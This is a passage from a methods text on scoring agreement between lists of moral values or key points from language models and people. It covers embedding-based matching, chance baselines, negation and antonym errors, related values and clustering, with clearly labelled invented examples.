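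### How list scores compare with human ratings

The closest evidence comes from research on key points, short sentences that each summarise an argument many people have made in a debate. *Do You Hear The People Sing?* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) scored lists of key points by average best match, measuring similarity with BLEURT and BARTScore, two trained models that rate how well one text matches another. The paper criticised ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, for counting shared words and ignoring meaning. *ArgCMV* (2025), a benchmark for summarising arguments, also reports soft scores, with soft F1 between 0.59 and 0.71 for six systems on an older dataset.

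Later tests found weaknesses in them. Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Enhancing Argument Summarization*, collected equal-sized sets of arguments that covered exactly 100%, 75% or 50% of the reference key points. They assigned every argument to the key point that BLEURT or BARTScore rated closest, and compared the results with those of a classifier trained to decide whether an argument matches a key point. The table gives the estimated coverage for posts from an online debate forum.

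| True coverage | BLEURT, closest key point | BARTScore, closest key point | Match-or-no-match classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| 75% | 91% | 92% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 70% |

Without a threshold, every argument goes to some key point even if none fits, so missing key points are hard to detect. BLEURT did better on the dataset the classifier was trained for, falling from 66% to 56%. The classifier followed true coverage more closely on both datasets, though it still overestimated coverage when half the key points were missing.

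Altemeyer and colleagues compared the scores directly with human counts. Four annotators judged how many reference key points each of 126 generated summaries covered. The following correlations with their average are for summaries on the same topic and side of the debate:

- Soft F1 with BLEURT, as Li and colleagues had recommended, had a correlation of −0.06.
- The best soft recall, which used BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.40.
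- Counting key points with any partner above a threshold reached 0.70 with the best matcher and threshold.
- A language model that read both lists and counted the covered points reached 0.80.

The first result is partly unfair to soft F1, since half of it is soft precision, which doesn't measure coverage. Li and colleagues also designed their score to reflect qualities that the coverage counts leave out, such as redundancy and how informative the key points are. Soft recall is a fairer comparison, but it still did much worse than the best thresholded score.

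That 0.70 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many combinations of matcher and threshold. One of the matchers was a sentence embedding model fine-tuned on key points, which is close to the method for moral lists. Its correlation rose from −0.06 at a threshold of 0.40 to 0.30 at 0.70 and 0.55 at 0.80. A thresholded score can therefore be better than an average, but only with a suitable threshold.

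Average best match has done well on shorter phrases. In *KPEval* (Wu, Yin and Chang, 2023), crowd workers gave 13,401 ratings of how similar keyphrases were to the closest phrase on another list. Best-match cosines from an embedding model trained on keyphrases had rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.79 with these ratings on two datasets, compared with 0.59 and 0.68 for exact matching. Cosines from another model, SpanBERT, did worse than exact matching. The workers chose the closest phrase themselves, as best match does, so their ratings can't show whether one-to-one matching would have been better.

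### Longer lists find more partners

An item with no true counterpart is more likely to find a false one on a longer list. If each pair has a false-match rate of f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false partner among n candidates is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

At a false-match rate of 5%, the chance that an item falsely matches at least one candidate is 19% with four candidates, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. For two lists of eight that share nothing, precision and recall would each average 0.34 if an item counts as matched when it has any partner. One-to-one matching would lower these averages only to between 0.26 and 0.34, because few of the false pairs compete for the same item. These figures are only rough, since errors are probably not independent in real lists, where one vague item can match many others.

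The effect can be large. On Khosravani and colleagues' other dataset, the classifier counted 83% of key points as covered when all of them were, and 65% when half were. If it recognised the covered ones equally often both times, it must have falsely matched about 47% of the missing ones. Each set contained 25 arguments, so a false-match rate of only 2.5% per pair would produce this.

Soft scores also rise with list length, because the highest of sixteen cosines is usually higher than the highest of eight. Suppose cosines between different values are normally distributed with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.10. Two lists that share no values would then score about 0.59 with eight items each and 0.63 with sixteen.

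A prompt that asks for more values can therefore make a model look more consistent. Unequal lengths can also distort a comparison between models and people. Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points that appeared only in the models' rubrics as points that appeared only in the human ones. If the models' rubrics were also longer overall, each human criterion had more chances to be wrongly matched and left out of the human-only count. This would make the ratio too high, though the size of the error can't be estimated from the figures.

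Khosravani and colleagues dealt with this by limiting each system to the number of key points in the reference list. That works for generated summaries, but cutting a list of values to a fixed length removes some of what the study is meant to measure.

List length also matters when researchers combine cases. If two runs share one of two values in one case and nine of ten in another, the average of the two F1 scores is 0.70. Pooling all the items first gives 10 out of 12, or 0.83, because the longer lists carry more weight. Averaging by case is usually better for moral dilemmas, since a longer list doesn't make a case more important.

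### A baseline from lists about other cases

Researchers can estimate how much agreement arises by chance by comparing lists about different cases. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) uses this idea for annotations that are too complex for ordinary kappa. For example, it treats translations of two different sentences as a substitute for random translations. Its measure is 1 minus the average distance between annotations of the same item, divided by the average distance between annotations of different items. If distance is 1 minus agreement, this becomes

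$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{other}}}{1 - S_{\text{other}}}$$

S_same is the average score for two lists about the same case, and S_other is the average for lists about different cases. A result of 0 means that two lists about the same case agree no more than lists about different cases, and 1 means full agreement. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

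For a comparison between two runs, the steps are:

1. Score the first run's list against the second run's list for each case, and average the scores.
2. Score the first run's list for each case against the second run's lists for other cases.
3. Average those scores, and calculate the corrected agreement.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for each prompt or model in the study.

A set of 100 cases gives 9,900 comparisons between different cases, none of which needs new embeddings. Every comparison must use the same text preparation, threshold and matching rule. If list lengths vary a lot between cases, each list should be replaced with one of about the same length from another case.

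Here are invented results for two prompts:

| | Prompt asking for a few values | Prompt asking for many values |
|---|---|---|
| F1, same case | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| F1, other cases | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Corrected agreement | 0.46 | 0.44 |

After correction, the second prompt no longer makes the model look more consistent. The baseline also makes soft scores easier to interpret. If lists about other cases had an average best match of 0.60, the hospital example's score of 0.76 would be about 0.40 after correction.

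Correcting for the baseline can remove real agreement. Honesty and autonomy come up in many moral cases, so lists about different cases sometimes share real values, and the correction treats this overlap as chance. Corrected agreement therefore measures how much two runs agree on what is specific to a case. If a model gives almost the same five values for every dilemma, S_same and S_other might both be 0.95. Its corrected agreement would then be 0, even though its lists match almost perfectly. Reporting the original score and the baseline alongside the corrected score makes this visible.

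It can also remove too little, because similarity that comes from a shared case stays in the score, as it does in the random-pair test. Hand-matching a few dozen pairs of lists, as people did for key points, shows how much of the remaining agreement is real.

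## Opposites and negations that score as matches

Suppose the advice to the doctor in the bus case is to keep quiet in one run and to tell the bus company in another. The table pairs values from the two runs' lists. The cosines are invented, and the brackets show whether each value is a reason for or against telling the company.

| First run | Second run | Cosine (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| duty not to disclose the diagnosis (against) | duty to disclose the diagnosis (for) | 0.93 |
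| respect for the driver's autonomy (against) | justified paternalism towards the driver (for) | 0.74 |
| the driver's well-being (against, to keep the job) | the driver's well-being (for, to avoid a seizure at the wheel) | 1.00 |
| safety of the passengers (for) | protecting people on the bus (for) | 0.72 |

At a threshold of 0.70, all four pairs match and F1 is 1.00. Under the labelling guide, the runs share only the passengers' safety, so F1 should be 0.25. The false matches occur exactly where the runs disagree, so collecting more lists will not average out the error.

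The three false matches have different causes. The duties about disclosure differ by the word "not". Autonomy and paternalism have opposite meanings. The two mentions of the driver's well-being differ only in the conclusion they support, so no embedding of the phrase alone could separate them.

### Why "not" barely changes the score

Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens. In a crude model of this, every word is a vector of length 1 at right angles to every other word. If no word repeats within a text, the cosine of two texts is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. "Duty to disclose" and "duty not to disclose" share three words and score 3/√(3 × 4), or 0.87. "Duty to disclose" and "obligation to inform" share only "to" and score 0.33.

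In a crude model that only counts words, adding one word to a text of n words gives a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)) with the original, so negation has less effect in longer items. For the 44-word sentence from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, word counting predicts about 0.99 for one added word and 0.98 for two, which may be why "not" lowered the cosine less than "very well" did. But this is one sentence in one embedding model, and trained models can do better than word counting.

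In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested short software and clinical instructions. A reversed instruction had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while a faithful restatement had an index of 0.06. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness had a cosine of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it. Frias used nine embedding set-ups on two tasks to compare reversals that kept most of the wording with restatements that changed most of it. In 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, every reversal scored higher than every restatement.

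The results were better when reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words. At an overlap of about 0.72, the two best set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Good embeddings therefore contain information about the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The best threshold typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, so one threshold worked poorly for both. Frias had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, so these figures are rough.

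Stripping prefixes helps a little. It lowers the crude model's score for "disclose" and "not disclose" from 0.87 to 0.71, because "not" then makes up more of the text. But "disclose" and "inform" still share no words.

### Antonyms occur in the same contexts

Embedding models place words close together when people use them in similar contexts, so opposites can score as matches. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) give the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*. Autonomy and paternalism likewise appear in the same discussions of medical ethics, often in the same sentence.

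Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, found that the cosines of synonyms and antonyms had distributions that looked much alike in several models, including recent ones from OpenAI. A small neural network trained on the difference between two words' vectors was much better at telling synonyms from antonyms. With OpenAI's larger model, it was right about 85% of the time, even though no word appeared in both the training and test pairs. Whole sentences have a similar problem. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), cosines between texts on one subject typically vary by only 0.05 to 0.10, even when the texts express opposite sentiments.

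Raising the threshold does not reliably exclude opposites. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), Tosun and colleagues grouped 15 million Turkish terms into sets of synonyms. They warn that even a cutoff of 0.85 often lets antonyms in, but don't report how many. They therefore used a low cutoff of 0.70 to collect 1.3 billion candidate pairs, then trained a classifier that takes both terms as input and labels them as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms (different members of one group, such as cats and dogs).

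| Relation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Antonyms | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Co-hyponyms | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The classifier recognised antonyms well, but about a quarter of the pairs it called synonyms had another label. The team kept only synonym predictions with a confidence above 0.70, which should remove some of these errors. They also classified each pair in both orders and dropped it if one order gave "synonym" and the other "antonym". This left 520 million pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied 98% of the labels in the dataset, so the scores mostly measure agreement with that model. Still, the labelling cost only about $65, and a similar classifier for moral terms seems feasible.

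Two phrases can be a true match when one negates the opposite of the other. "Avoiding paternalism" means nearly the same as "respect for autonomy", so a rule that rejected every pair containing an antonym or a single "not" would miss some true matches.

### Negation in the vector and in the score

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied models such as CLIP, which embed images and captions in the same space. For many kinds of object, they ranked photographs by their similarity to a caption naming the object ("a dog") and to its negation ("no dog"). The two rankings correlated at 0.94. For the "no" captions, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time.

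The negation had nevertheless changed the caption's vector. The difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with a cosine of 0.62. Ranking photographs by this difference alone placed those without the object higher 70% of the time. In the full similarity score, the much larger part of the vector that represents the object outweighed this difference.

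Alshehri and colleagues got a better result by handling the negation outside the model. They estimated the evidence p that the object was present and scored the negated caption as 1 − p. This ranked photographs without the object higher 89% of the time, compared with 9% to 19% for five fine-tuned versions of CLIP. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports a negation direction in CLIP and uses it to correct the vectors without retraining. Larger models do not seem to solve the problem for images. In *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), unmodified models scored 61% to 65%, regardless of model size, on a test of rejecting images that contain an excluded object.

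The results for images may not carry over fully to pairs of texts, because two texts can both contain a negation. Strengthening the negation part of the vectors would push "duty not to disclose" away from "duty to disclose", but could also pull it towards "duty not to deceive". Still, Nastase and Merlo reach a conclusion about sentences similar to the one for images, that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions which cosine does not reflect.

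### How much newer models have improved

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared sentences with their paraphrases and negations. On average, the negation scored higher than a rough paraphrase in 52% of cases and higher than a close paraphrase in 23%.

Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the model has to pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that mix negations with antonyms. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. An equivalent task for moral values would be recognising that "the doctor should not be paternalistic" restates "the doctor should respect the driver's autonomy".

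| Model | Accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older) | 32% | 45% |
| Eight newer general-purpose models, average | 59% | 74% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 55% | 72% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 59% | 72% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 82% | 87% |

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. The best one still chose wrongly almost one time in five, and the other two models built on large language models did no better than the average of the eight smaller ones.

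Cao's reweighting leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how much each position in the vector counts. Cao took 200 examples, each with a text, a paraphrase and a negation. For each position k, Cao measured how much more it added to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negation. If v̄ₖ is the average of this difference, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar{v}_i}}$$

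where a larger a favours the useful positions more strongly. The method needs examples like the texts it will handle. Weights learned from simple negations raised the eight models' average on SemAntoNeg by only 2 points, compared with 15 points for weights learned from SemAntoNeg's own examples.

Search models have become better at handling negation too. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated a test that uses two documents differing only in a negation and two questions, one matching each document. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Most models in the original study did no better than guessing. Some newer models that embed each text separately did better, and language models that read the texts together scored highest, though still below people. Training on one negation dataset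 did not reliably help on another, so encoders fine-tuned for negation, like those in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), need testing on moral items before anyone relies on them.

### What SQuID can and cannot separate

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) recovered oppositions between values by subtracting an average. They used a questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory, that measures 19 values with 57 statements such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time". Conflicting values, such as conformity and self-direction, correlate negatively in people's answers. But raw embeddings of the statements show hardly any negative correlations, because the statements share so much wording and form.

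SQuID averages the 57 embeddings and subtracts that average from each one, after which negative correlations appear. Across the 171 possible pairs of values, the correlations from embeddings tracked those from people in 49 countries fairly well (r = 0.74), explaining 55% of the variance.

Subtracting a set's own average always produces some negative correlations, but here they tend to occur between values that conflict in people's answers.

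This works for a fixed questionnaire partly because its designers wrote three statements for each value and covered the range of values evenly. The average therefore lies near the middle, with conflicting values on different sides of it. Free lists lack this balance, so the average would again have to come from many varied cases. The method might then help separate autonomy from paternalism, but this would need testing.

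Subtracting the average vector is unlikely to separate a duty from its negation, because it removes the same vector from both items and the distance between them does not change. If the average accounts for half of each vector's squared length, as in the earlier model of template wording, the cosine for "duty to disclose" and "duty not to disclose" falls from 0.93 to 0.86. The cosine for privacy and confidentiality falls from 0.76 to 0.52, so the opposites still score higher than the true match.

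Pellert and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with questionnaires that measure one trait from both ends, for example with "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless". They suggest subtracting a separate average for each kind of item, but have not tested this. A researcher would also need to know each item's direction beforehand, and could then more simply use the direction itself.

### How often opposites occur

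Explicit opposites should be rare in lists of values, because models asked for values name positive ones such as honesty and privacy. They should be common in duties and constraints ("do not disclose") and in rubric criteria ("does not assume that the driver is lying"). Negation appears in 9% to 32% of sentences in the English corpora that van den Elsen and colleagues cite. A negated item causes a false match only if the other list contains its positive counterpart, which happens less often.

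In *eTracer* (2026), annotators linked sentences in long answers to evidence in the cited documents. They found 4,565 supporting pairs and 94 contradicting ones, about 2%. The share of contradictions is probably higher when two models reach opposite verdicts on a contested case. One value can also support opposite conclusions in any list, even one of only positive nouns.

Rubric criteria can also differ in strength, which may be even harder to detect than negation. With one embedding set-up, Frias found that a negated instruction scored lower than a faithful rewrite in 43% to 44% of comparisons. When "must" was changed to "should", the weakened instruction scored lower than the faithful rewrite in none of the comparisons on one set of texts and in 13% on another. If strength matters to the study, it needs a separate label.

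### Recording direction separately

The most direct repair is to keep direction out of the cosine altogether, as Alshehri and colleagues did with negated captions. The direction labels from the labelling guide make this possible:

1. Name one act for each case, such as "the doctor tells the bus company".
2. Label each item's direction (for, against or either), using the answer it came from.
3. Compare only items with the same direction, and compare "either" items with everything.

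In the opening example, the first run has one item in favour of telling the company and the second has four. This leaves four pairs to score instead of 16, and only the passengers' safety matches, so F1 falls to the correct 0.25. The label also works when negation is combined with an antonym. "Avoiding paternalism" and "respect for autonomy" both count against telling, so they can still match.

The label has to refer to the act, because a single text can favour one value and oppose another. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports texts whose ratings correlated positively with one value and negatively with another, usually its opposite in Schwartz's theory.

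People seem to find it fairly easy to judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. In *eTracer*, the two annotators' kappa for this judgment was 0.92 on sentences both had accepted as evidence. Language models may be less reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. If a model assigns the labels, a person should check a sample of them.

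A study that only counts which values a model names should not filter by direction. It still needs a test of the items' wording to reject the pair about disclosure.

### Testing entailment both ways

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference models classify a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Values must first be written as full sentences, such as "The doctor has a duty to disclose the diagnosis", because a noun like "autonomy" is neither true nor false on its own.

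If each sentence entails the other, the items count as the same. If only one entails the other, one item is probably broader than the other. If neither entails the other, the items count as different.

Rejecting only the pairs that the model labels as contradictions would let some false matches through. Many philosophers hold that duties can conflict, so the doctor could have both a duty to disclose and a duty not to. A model could therefore reasonably label these two sentences "neither", and the false match would remain.

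The evidence for replacing cosine with an inference model is mixed. When Frias tested this, the model gave a faithful rewrite the better score in 83% of comparisons on one set of texts, but in only 53% on a set written separately, which is close to chance. The second set had 40 pairs, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Researchers should therefore try the model on their own items before relying on it. A judge model is another option.

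To save computing, they can run it only on pairs that pass the cosine threshold. It then removes false matches but cannot recover true matches that scored below the threshold.

### Adding opposites to the calibration set

A random sample of pairs may contain too few opposites to show how the method handles them. The *eTracer* team had this problem with its 94 contradictions and constructed more. For moral lists, researchers can take a few dozen items and write four versions of each, following Frias's design. These versions are for "duty to disclose the diagnosis to the company":

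| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | duty to reveal the diagnosis to the company | obligation to inform the employer about the epilepsy |
| Opposite meaning | duty not to disclose the diagnosis to the company | obligation to keep the patient's condition secret from the employer |

The two versions within a column are about equally close in wording, so comparing them shows whether the score reflects direction. Comparing the opposite in similar wording with the paraphrase in different wording shows what will usually happen in practice.

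Someone outside the project should write a second set of texts. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and altered texts) was 75%, but fell to 53% on the separately written texts.

The written pairs should stay out of the weighted sample that sets the threshold, because opposites are far more common among them than in real lists. Their error rate can still help estimate how many false matches opposites would cause. If half of the written opposites passed the threshold and 2% of all pairs in the study were opposites (invented figures), opposites alone would turn 1% of all pairs into false matches. For two lists of eight values with five in common, that is too many to reach 90% precision at 85% recall.

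## Related but distinct values, and values of different breadth

Direction labels only separate values that favour different acts, so they can't separate the driver's livelihood from the driver's autonomy, which are both reasons for the doctor to keep quiet. Embedding models often give such pairs high similarity scores because people discuss the two values together. They can also give a high score to a broad value paired with a narrow version of it. Both errors matter more when researchers merge thousands of labels into a few dozen.

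### Discussed together, but different

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, describe two ways words can be close. Coffee and beer are similar because they belong to the same category and can often replace each other in a sentence. Coffee and a mug are related because they play different parts in the same scene. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built a test around this difference, *SimLex-999*, in which pairs that are related but not similar, such as Freud and psychology, get a low rating.

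Sameness is stricter than either. Coffee and beer are similar, but nobody would count them as one drink.

Cosine tracks neither similarity nor relatedness well. Xiao and colleagues compared human ratings of 659 word pairs with cosines from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The rank correlation was 0.35 for similarity and 0.18 for relatedness. A small network given the same model's embeddings and trained on 71,346 pairs rated by language models reached 0.67 and 0.51. But the network also used WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words by category, and a WordNet measure alone reached 0.62 for similarity. WordNet has no entry for a phrase like "respect for the driver's livelihood", so the gain may not carry over to lists of moral values.

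Privacy and transparency are related values that often conflict. Both concern who may know what. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, found transparency in 73 and privacy in 47, so at least 36 must contain both. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines privacy as preventing leaks of sensitive data, and transparency as disclosing details of a system, including the data behind it. If a hospital published the patient records it used to train an AI system, the system would become more transparent, but the patients would lose privacy.

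Other pairs come apart in less obvious ways:

| Pair | A case where they differ | What a merge would hide |
|---|---|---|
| privacy / transparency | publishing the records behind a hospital's AI system | the conflict that makes the case hard |
| fairness / equality | equal bonuses for someone who worked all year and someone who joined in December | the dispute over whether equal shares are fair |
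| honesty / transparency | the doctor tells no lies but does not volunteer the diagnosis | the option of staying silent without lying |
| safety / well-being | taking the car keys from an elderly parent | what the precaution costs the person it protects |

Fairness and equality are the hardest of these, because some people think fairness is equality. Chochlakis and colleagues mention recent work that splits fairness into equality and proportionality (roughly, reward in line with contribution). Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar split for AI systems, between equal treatment of individuals and equal outcomes across groups. They connect equal treatment with the lowest overall error.

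Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population. One system is wrong about 5% of the majority and 15% of the minority, or 6% of people overall. Another is wrong about 10% of each group. The first is fairer if fairness means fewer errors overall, and the second is fairer if it means equal error rates across groups. Two answers could therefore both list "fairness" and recommend different systems. Merging fairness with equality would build the second definition into the measurement.

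### When the scores overlap

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, looked up the nearest neighbours of three value words in text-embedding-3-large. Some of the cosines were:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| dignity / decency | 0.82 |
| fairness / justice | 0.69 |
| fairness / farness | 0.67 |
| dignity / honesty | 0.61 |
| dignity / arrogance | 0.58 |
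| well-being / happiness | 0.55 |
| well-being / welfare | 0.54 |

Well-being and welfare are close to synonyms, but the pair scores lower than dignity and arrogance, so any threshold that accepts the first pair also accepts the second. "Farness", a rare word for distance, is almost as close to fairness as justice is. Equality is not among the ten nearest words to fairness, so its score was probably no higher than 0.62. These are single words, which some embedding models handle badly, and phrases might do better.

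The sketch below shows the general problem using invented scores for 100 pairs that mean the same thing and 100 that are related but different. Each block stands for two pairs.

```
Cosine       Same value            Related but different
0.90-1.00    ██
0.80-0.90    ██████████            ██
0.70-0.80    █████████████████     ████████
0.60-0.70    ██████████████        █████████████████
0.50-0.60    ██████                ████████████████
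0.40-0.50    █                     ███████
```

A similarity threshold of 0.70 accepts 58 of the pairs that express the same value and 20 of the pairs whose values are related but distinct. At 0.60 the counts are 86 and 54, and at 0.80 they are 24 and 4. No threshold separates the two groups, because their similarity scores cover much the same range.

The problem is worse in real lists, which usually contain more related pairs than same pairs. With three related pairs for every same pair, more than half of the matches at a threshold of 0.70 would be false. Even at 0.80, a third would be false, and the method would miss three quarters of the true matches.

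### Values of different breadth

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected values such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother" from people's and models' explanations of moral judgments. Each is a narrow case of well-being. Cosine similarity is the same whichever value comes first, so it can't show which is broader or whether one includes the other.

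Shared wording can also make two narrow items look closer to each other than to the broad value that covers them. In the word-counting model used earlier for negation, the phrases about Michael and the brother share three words and score 3/√(4 × 5), or 0.67, while "well-being" and the phrase about the brother score 1/√5, or 0.45.

People who disagree can give reasons that fit the same broad label. In one dilemma from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the writer has two children and could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. One answer sides with the writer because parents owe more to their children. Another says the writer is wrong because family comes first. Both reasons fit the label "family", but the narrower labels "duty to one's children" and "support for a brother" would distinguish them.

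Very narrow labels have the opposite fault. "Emotional well-being of Michael" is very unlikely to recur in another case, so a study that counts values across many dilemmas needs broader labels, though one that compares two runs on the same dilemma can keep the detail.

Embeddings seem to capture a broad subject better than a narrow question within it. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) used citations to sort scientific papers into sub-fields, and then into narrower research agendas. Yoo embedded the titles and abstracts of 1.6 million papers with four models and looked at each paper's ten nearest neighbours. Between 45% and 52% of these neighbours shared the paper's sub-field, but only 15% to 21% shared its agenda.

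Part of that drop occurred because a typical agenda had too few papers to fill ten places, even with a perfect ranking. Agendas with more than one paper had 19 on average, but the 1.6 million papers were less than half of those Yoo had sorted, which left eight or nine per agenda. Although abstracts are also much longer than value labels, the result still suggests that an embedding model will identify "well-being" more reliably than which kind of well-being, or whose.

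### How chains form in clusters

When a study compares two lists one to one, a false match affects only a few items. Studies that count values across thousands of answers usually merge labels into clusters, and there one false match can lead to another. In this invented chain, each label has a cosine of at least 0.70 with the next:

- privacy / control over personal information: 0.78
- control over personal information / informed consent: 0.72
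- informed consent / keeping patients informed: 0.74
- keeping patients informed / transparency: 0.80

Merging every pair with a cosine of 0.70 or higher puts all five labels in one cluster. Privacy and transparency then count as the same value, even if the cosine between them is only 0.45.

Chains can drift quickly. A cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle θ of about 46 degrees, so two steps in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees:

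$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1 = 2(0.70)^2 - 1 = -0.02$$

Two labels that both match a third can therefore have embeddings at right angles to each other. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.70 after two steps, each step would need a cosine of at least √0.85, or about 0.92. This is the worst case for two steps, and in most chains the labels will stay closer together.

Whether chains form depends on the clustering method. Agglomerative clustering starts with every label in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members, so one similar pair is enough to join two large groups. Complete linkage uses their farthest members, so every pair in a cluster has to pass the threshold and chains can't form. Average linkage falls between the two. Huang and colleagues used k-means, which assigns each label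 to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. This avoids chains, but a label that fits no cluster well still has to join one.

Someone then has to name each cluster. If the cluster containing the five labels above is named "information rights", an answer that lists privacy and an answer that lists transparency both count as mentioning information rights. A reader who sees only the cluster names can't tell which of the two values each answer listed.

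*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), an early study of AI guidelines, had a related problem. It used cosines between word vectors to expand its keyword lists for ten topics. For example, it added "unfair" to the list for "fairness", which does no harm in a search for texts about fairness. The study found more topics in the guidelines with the longer lists and concluded that its analysis had become more accurate. But finding more topics doesn't show that the added words belong on the lists, because adding keywords can never reduce the number of topics found.

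### How *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* arrived at 60 values

Russo and colleagues took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared the forum's verdicts and explanations with those of ten language models. An adapted version of Sorensen and colleagues' system extracted the values from every explanation, which gave 3,783 different expressions. The version published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026 describes how the researchers reduced these to 60:

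1. They embedded every expression with text-embedding-3-large and used agglomerative clustering, which produced 73 clusters.
2. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster, removed redundancies and moved expressions to clusters that suited them better.
3. Five annotators merged overlapping clusters, moved misfits and deleted incoherent entries. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

The 73 clusters had a silhouette score of 0.09. For a single expression, this score is

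$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all expressions. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and about 0 when a typical expression lies on the border between two. A negative score means that an expression is closer to another cluster than to its own.

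A score of 0.09 is close to the border between clusters. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, an expression could get this score with an average cosine of 0.545 to its own cluster and 0.50 to the next one. The average probably includes some clear clusters and many expressions that would fit better in another cluster. In the preprint of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) describe 0.09 as the best score they reached. The embeddings therefore gave little reason to prefer 73 clusters to some other number.

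The silhouette score describes the clusters before GPT-4o-mini and the annotators changed them, so the final 60 values may be much better. It also measures only distances between vectors, so a tight cluster could still combine values that people would keep apart.

The annotators' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all started from the same 73 clusters, which a model had already tidied. Their instructions gave an estimate of 30 to 45 minutes for the task, which is less than a second for each of the 3,783 expressions, so they can't have checked most of them carefully. The instructions also gave no rule for deciding when two values are the same. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect the annotators' subjectivity.

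### Could the merging explain the gap?

The paper's main finding about values is that models use a narrower set than people do. The models' ten most common values make up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appear on both lists.

These shares depend on where one value ends and the next begins. The published list has separate entries for care, compassion, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity. Suppose that people and models express this group of concerns equally often, but models nearly always use the standard word (invented figures):

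| Share of all mentions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| care | 24% | 6% |
| compassion | 4% | 7% |
| consideration | 1% | 6% |
| thoughtfulness | 1% | 5% |
| sensitivity | 0% | 6% |
| all five merged | 30% | 30% |

The models look much more concentrated when the five values are counted separately, but merging the values into one removes the difference. Differences in vocabulary could therefore be mistaken for differences in values.

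The published figures limit how much this could explain. Freedom, the tenth most common value among people, has 2.1% of their mentions, so no value outside their top ten can have more. Even if all five values in the table were merged, they would make up at most 14.7% of people's mentions, while care and compassion alone make up 19.3% of the models'. Autonomy merged with freedom, individualism and self-reliance would make up at most 11.8% of people's mentions, while autonomy alone makes up 22.3% of the models'. Regrouping people's mentions would close the whole gap only if about 72% of those outside their top ten moved into the top ten.

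These limits assume that each label contains the expressions it should. This is hard to check from the published list, which has 59 entries instead of 60 and leaves out honesty, even though honesty is in both top tens.

Other evidence also counts against the worry. Russo and colleagues used the same extraction system and 60 values for people's and models' answers, so a label that is too broad would usually raise both top-ten shares. When they prompted models with value profiles based on people's answers, the models' top-ten share fell to 51.3%, so the categories can register more varied answers. But the prompts named the 60 values, and the models may have just repeated them.

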